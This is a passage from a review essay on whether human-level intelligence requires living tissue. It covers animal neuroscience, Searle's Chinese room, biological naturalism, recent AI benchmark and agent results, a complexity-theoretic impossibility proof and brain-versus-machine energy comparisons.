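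Other recent work suggests that birds and mammals think with related parts in rather different arrangements. According to *Conscious birds*, a 2025 review, only the sensory parts of the bird pallium have layers and columns like those of the cortex. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced the wiring between two visual areas in pigeons and found connections in both directions, with one direction dominant. Mammals' visual areas also connect in both directions. According to *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs during vertebrate forebrain evolution* (2026), many cell populations have stayed alike even where the layout of the forebrain has changed.

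### Octopuses and the molecules of memory

The octopus is a more distant comparison, since its last common ancestor with people had no brain. Octopuses have large brain areas for memory and learn well. Mallatt and Feinberg compare them with vertebrates only in outline, because scientists know much less about their circuits. When Mallatt and Feinberg wrote, nobody had looked in octopuses or their relatives for the circuits that mark experiences as good or bad in vertebrates and insects.

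The evidence is clearest for memory. In 2008 Tal Shomrat, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues taught octopuses to avoid attacking an object. In some animals they first stimulated a pathway in the vertical lobe so strongly that its synapses were already at full strength. In others they cut the pathway. Both groups remembered the lesson poorly the next day, which suggests that octopuses form long-term memories by strengthening synapses there, much as mammals do in the hippocampus. But the strengthening in octopuses does not need NMDA receptors, on which much of it depends in mammals, so the mechanism is the same only if it is described without its molecular details.

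Bickle argues that very different animals can also share molecular mechanisms. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When researchers altered one protein in the chain, the animals could still learn and form short-term memories but not long-term ones. Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves vary between species, so the dispute about how finely to describe things arises again at the molecular level.

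Every animal in these studies consists of living cells, most of which inherited the same chemistry. Such evidence can show whether evolution produced one mechanism or several, but not which mechanisms an engineer could use. A hard disk, for example, keeps information for years without any of the proteins in Bickle's chain.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle argued more directly that a program could not be enough for a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to pass out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would do just what he does, so Searle concludes that it would not understand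 Chinese either.

He later set out the reasoning as premises:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have thoughts with meanings.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

He added that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those by which brains do it. He did not say that only neurons have such powers. He thought Martians with quite different brains might have minds, and that whether they did was a factual question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. His view is therefore compatible with an artificial mind, as long as something more than its program makes it a mind.

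The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and understanding may belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first would have no access to what the second understands. Neither side has a test to show which description is right.

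Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third premise in 1990. They described a man in a dark room who waves a magnet to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The theory is true, but he sees no light because he waves the magnet far too slowly. They argued that the Chinese room could mislead people in the same way, because nobody has good intuitions about a process so large and slow. The analogy weakens the main support for denying that symbols can acquire meaning from the way a system uses them, though it does not prove that they can.

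Searle denies that running the right program is enough to give a computer understanding or any other mental state, but he doesn't dispute that it could be intelligent in the sense of being capable. His Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room answers questions as well as a person who speaks Chinese, so someone could safely follow its directions in Beijing.

### Metabolism and experience

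Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who has written widely about octopuses, argues on biological grounds that the material might matter. In a BSPS review of his octopus book, *Other Minds*, Polger observes that Godfrey-Smith often finds similar effects with different causes. So he accepts much variety among minds, but in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) he argues that this variety may not extend to computers.

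He starts from metabolism, the chemistry by which cells take in energy and maintain themselves. This chemistry happens in water at the scale of nanometres, where heat constantly throws molecules about and cells get work done by biasing this random motion. Minds evolved as part of this activity, to control bodies that had to keep themselves going. His second premise is that experience may depend on the fine detail of what a brain does and not just on a broad pattern of inputs and outputs. A computer can represent a brain's chemistry and electrical rhythms in its memory, but its circuits have nothing like them. If both premises are true, a simulated brain would not do everything that matters for experience.

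The main argument on the other side is Chalmers's case of gradual neuron replacement. Godfrey-Smith can answer that chips which copied only the signals between neurons would change much else in the brain, including its electrical fields and metabolism, so the patient would not keep the same organisation and Chalmers's principle would not apply. Both sides need to know which details matter, and neither the evolution of minds nor the replacement case settles that. The conclusion mainly concerns subjective experience and mental states that involve it, such as pain. A computer could lack these and still solve the problems that animals solve.

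### Seth's biological naturalism

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) makes the most prominent recent case for tying consciousness to life. Seth first tries to explain why people expect machines to become conscious. People are both intelligent and conscious, so they assume that the two go together, and they readily see human qualities in anything that talks. Seth thinks both tendencies are biases, and that a machine could keep becoming more intelligent without becoming conscious.

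He then challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computer's program can be separated from the machine, but he thinks what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is. Some neurons, for instance, respond directly to the body's metabolism. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the page for an interview with him, suggests that a complete simulation of a brain would therefore have to include metabolism as well. He proposes that brains constantly predict the causes of their sensory signals, and that the most basic of these predictions regulate the body and keep it alive. In his view, we experience that regulation as feelings such as hunger and fear. He concludes that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

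Seth does not claim to have proved this. He considers conscious machines unlikely on the present path, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical commentary, notes that he is open to conscious AI that is in some relevant sense alive.

Kleiner's published commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes Seth's approach but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. This is a serious problem for the argument. If consciousness depends on self-regulation, or on processing that is inseparable from its material, engineers might build a machine that has that property but that nobody would call alive. Seth would then have shown that consciousness needs more than computation, but not that it needs life. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*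 makes the more familiar objection that a simulated calculator really adds. Simulated rain is not rain, however, so the objection works only if consciousness is more like adding, which Seth disputes.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further than Seth. They reject the view that consciousness arises from matter and take experience to be fundamental. In their theory, a body that maintains itself by metabolism is the necessary outward sign of a conscious subject, so an AI can only imitate one. They answer the objection that a machine might have its own experiences without such a body by saying that these would be so unlike ours that people should not call them consciousness. That reply protects the theory partly by restricting what the word "consciousness" covers. But they too set no limit on what an AI can do, since their paper begins with an AI that imitates human emotion perfectly.

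The case for living matter would also be a case against machine intelligence if some abilities required consciousness. Mallatt and Feinberg believe that consciousness evolved because it helps an animal rank what it senses by importance, foresee the results of its actions and choose among them. If nothing else could do these jobs, a machine without consciousness could not match a person. Yet a chess program ranks moves, looks ahead and chooses, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Defenders of living matter would have to name a task that requires experience itself, not just the ranking, foresight and choice that experience helps animals with.

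## Where the views part, and what present AI systems show

Most of the writers discussed so far agree that the brain is a physical system and that some artificial system could in principle be as capable. They disagree about whether a machine must copy the brain to match it, how much of the brain's physical detail its abilities depend on, and whether cost and size matter to the question. Present AI systems provide the most evidence on the first of these disagreements, because they run on silicon and leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry.

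### Does matching a brain require copying it?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still hold that a machine could match people only with a mathematical model of them, and that no such model is possible. Chirimuuta thinks copying is necessary only for human-like intelligence, and that an alien kind may be possible without it. Rapaport and Carlsmith expect that a program could get the same results by other methods.

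A machine that handled the full range of human tasks by methods unlike the brain's would show that copying the brain is unnecessary. The best evidence that copying is necessary would be a task that people do reliably but programs keep failing, however much computing power and data developers provide. Chess and Go once looked like such tasks.

Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions was a more recent candidate. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small turn-based games. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The test also counts the player's actions, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy.

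ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores differ because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used two harnesses (the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

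The lower score is the right one for comparing models. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 percent. The higher score is still relevant to what silicon can do, because people playing the games also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 98.6 percent with the other. Most of the improvement from mediocre to excellent play came from a better arrangement of memory, with no change of material.

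Newer models score about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 (released 17 November 2026), 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores can't safely be compared with Astra's 62.7, because scores on this test can come from either harness, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

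Astra also worked in ways that few people would. It kept notes in its own shorthand, with the coordinates of objects and lists of planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. The human players had no such tools, so that test is not a fair comparison. But like Deep Blue, Astra succeeded without a model of anyone's brain.

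These games are a narrow test. Their rules never change, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98 percent, which means it solved all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected version. Few mathematicians could solve problems across so many specialised fields. But somebody else chose each problem and made sure it had a definite answer, whereas a working mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

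Landgrebe and Smith reject evidence of this kind, arguing that models may have seen test questions during training, that some tests contain errors, and that developers tune their systems to score well. All three happen. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has had access to many of the problems. But errors in an answer key usually lower a good solver's score, so they are a poor explanation for a score near 100 percent. Access to the problems is a more serious concern.

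This problem is less serious for ARC-AGI-3, because the main scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. Developers can still prepare their models on similar games. A good score would then show skill at a familiar type of game, which is less impressive than skill at anything new. Neither benchmark tests Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, which concerns open-ended settings where the past may be a poor guide to the future.

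### Where AI agents still fail

Research is more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. An agent is a model that can take many steps on its own, such as running programs and searching the web. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model starts receiving data unlike the data it learned from.

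The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments on graphics chips. The original researchers then graded each agent's paper from 1 to 6, as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to those of the original researchers.

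The agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have been conclusive, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

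The agents also needed some help. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day when the agents submitted drafts that the agents themselves rated below the standard for acceptance, and asked them to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

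Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question, but bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers were not good enough.

This is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith than any complaint about benchmarks, because the agents failed at a task that skilled people can do. It is not yet evidence that silicon is the obstacle. The agents stopped making good decisions well before they ran out of money, and better training might improve those decisions on the same chips. The case for a deeper obstacle would be stronger if agents kept failing in this way through several generations of models.

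OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The experiment would still need to be repeated with the new model, since the rating can't replace it.

Reliability is a problem on shorter tasks too. In one test, a model has to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, for example to work out what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model with a 91 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt would get about the same score. That accuracy may be good enough for a first draft,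 but an employer would still want someone to check the figures.

### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Some critics argue that success on particular tasks can never amount to human-level ability, because the general problem is too hard. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They are willing to treat human thought as a form of computation, but they argue against the usual way of building AI, which is to train a system on examples of what people do.

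They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, a source that produces situations and suitable responses with certain probabilities. A situation might be a conversation so far, and a suitable response might be a sensible next remark. She can use any learning method, and her task is to find a program, below a certain length, that responds suitably more often than chance.

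According to the proof, this problem is NP-hard. Roughly, a method that always solved it in a reasonable time would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, including some notoriously difficult scheduling problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A reasonable time here is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time doubled with each small increase in size, problems would soon become too large for any computer to solve.

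Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys". This conclusion is about feasibility and does not contradict the digital claim, since a program that matches a person could exist even if nobody could find it by learning from examples.

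The proof depends on the engineer knowing little at the start. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". If the engineer has good reason to look only at programs of a certain kind, her problem may be much easier.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a more basic flaw. The abstract and informal introduction of the paper he criticises are about human behaviour, but its proof allows any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. So the proof shows, at most, that no fast method can learn all such distributions. Human behaviour is only one of them and might be among the easier ones to learn.

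Suppose each situation is a message and the suitable response is that message encrypted with a secret key. A short program can do the encryption, but if the cipher is good, nobody can work out that program from examples. So no learning method succeeds on every distribution. Learning to hold a conversation may be easier, because nobody designed conversation to hide its rules.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for how real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which can make a hard problem easy when the favoured patterns fit it. Guerzhoy thinks these are fundamental barriers. He does not claim to have shown that learning human-level intelligence is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

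The success of language models does not refute the theorem. The theorem concerns how the work grows as the problem gets larger, and good performance on problems of one size is little evidence about that growth. But these models predict human writing far better than chance, which is a good reason to doubt that human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer neurons to silicon. As Chirimuuta notes, results of this kind measure the resources an algorithm needs in any medium, whereas her own argument is about what living tissue can do with few resources. If human behaviour were intractable to learn from examples, it would be intractable for a learner made of neurons too. Children do learn it, presumably because their brains start out favouring the right sorts of pattern. An engineer may be able to build similar initial biases into a silicon system.

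### How much physical detail do the brain's abilities need?

Chirimuuta, Cao and Conrad think the brain's abilities depend on many chemical and structural details, most of which Carlsmith's main estimates leave out. Chirimuuta treats dependence on the material as a matter of degree, and she places the brain near the strong end of the range.

AI systems bear on this only indirectly. Astra can learn a new game without anything like neurochemistry, so learning such games does not require it. The brain might still use its chemistry to do the same thing. Similarly, a biologist could learn little from aeroplanes about which feathers a bird could do without.

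The most direct test would be to remove details one at a time from a simulated nervous system. If the simulated animal could still learn and act normally without most of the chemistry, Chirimuuta's position would be much weaker. Carlsmith's range would probably be too low if each simplification removed some important ability.

Chirimuuta asks for estimates of the computation needed to simulate one neural circuit's chemistry. These estimates would also indicate whether analogue or quantum computers might run the simulation with less energy. That would matter to her conclusion, because an efficient analogue chip could be an alternative to living cells.

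Learning offers another test. Suppose engineers added a simplified model of synaptic chemistry to an artificial network, and the network then learned language from as few words as a child hears. Critics of today's networks would be right that the chemistry matters. But if the improved network ran efficiently on ordinary chips, the result would also count against Chirimuuta, because the model of the chemistry would have worked in another material.

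A system that depends on a particular material is not necessarily less capable. Chirimuuta remarks that today's deep-learning models are arguably practically medium dependent, because they are feasible only on specialised hardware. Nobody could run Astra on a machine made of brass gears, for example. Brains and AI systems may therefore each need their own kind of hardware, but this doesn't settle whether one can do what the other does.

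### Do cost and size belong to the question?

Functionalists such as Putnam usually leave out energy use and size. Deutsch does too, because he is asking what the laws of physics allow. Chirimuuta complains that philosophers of mind tend to dismiss energy requirements as limits that better technology will remove. Like Thagard and Dettmers, she counts such limits as part of the question. For her, a computation that needed a planet-sized computer and all the sun's energy for a billion years would be physically impossible for practical purposes.

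No experiment can show which question is the right one, because that depends on what someone needs to know. Someone asking whether intelligence requires living tissue can ignore the cost of electricity, but someone deciding whether to build a data centre cannot. People go wrong when they answer one question with evidence about the other. There would be little left to argue about if engineers built a silicon machine that matched a person's intelligence, weighed no more than a brain and used no more power.

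Energy per task is a better measure for comparing today's machines with brains than the total power of a data centre, which is often used. A data centre may draw 100 million watts, five million times as much as a brain, but it serves a great many people at once.

Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines kept ready. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good reply, her brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, about 14 times as much as the machine. The Gemini figure is for a short, ordinary request, and a model that reasons for a long time uses far more.

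ARC-AGI-3 allows a comparison on the same task, though only a rough one. The human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. ARC Prize assumed that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour:

20 watts × 1/6 hour ≈ 3.3 watt-hours per game, worth about 0.067 cents.

There is no matching measurement for Astra, but there is a price. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Most of that presumably pays for chips, staff and profit. If electricity made up just 1 percent of it, each game would have taken

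$3.42 ÷ $0.20 per kilowatt-hour ≈ 17 kilowatt-hours,

about 5,000 times what the brain used. The 1 percent is only an illustration. But for Astra to have used as little energy as the brain, electricity would have to be about one part in 500,000 of the price, which is hard to believe. So a machine can use less energy than a brain on a short written answer and vastly more on a puzzle that takes a person ten minutes.

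Comparing costs in dollars gives yet another ratio. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 a session and $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 per solved game. Astra cost about 19 times as much. This compares a wage with a commercial price, and neither is a good measure of how efficiently the player thinks.

### Training, and the machine that one copy needs

None of these figures includes training. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to work out an example. Training it took 30.84 million hours of work by single chips, each drawing up to 700 watts:

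30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours.

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. By this measure, training the model took about 6,000 times as much energy as raising a brain to adulthood. This comparison leaves out the energy used for cooling and failed experiments in developing the model, as well as the energy used by the rest of the body and by the evolution that produced the brain's design.

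The training energy per reply depends on how much people use the model. It would be about 0.2 watt-hours, close to Google's figure for answering a prompt, if spread over 100 billion replies, but about 20 megawatt-hours if spread over a thousand.

The gap in data is larger than the gap in energy. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 100,000 times what a child hears by her early teens. Children also learn by looking, touching and being corrected, so a word count understates their experience. Even so, the difference suggests that brains learn language by a method that needs much less data.

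Astra's results complicate this, because it needed fewer actions than most people on an unfamiliar game. A system that takes in enormous amounts of data during training can therefore still learn a new task from little experience. A person who has played hundreds of games also picks up the next one quickly, and Astra's training was perhaps closer to this kind of practice, on a far larger scale.

The size claim depends on how large a machine a single copy needs, which energy per reply does not show. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six 80-gigabyte H100 cards. Together the cards weigh about 7 kilograms, five times as much as a brain, and draw about 2,100 watts. Sharing them among many users keeps the energy per reply low, but a single user would still need all six. The model is also far less capable than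 Astra and does not match a person, so the factor of five is not a value for R.

Silicon machines have done as well as people or better at learning ARC-AGI-3's games and solving FrontierMath's problems. These results support the digital claim for those tasks. They also go beyond it by showing that such machines already exist and that someone could afford to run them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell well short at open-ended research. None of these results supports the size claim, because none of the tests limited the machine's mass or power.
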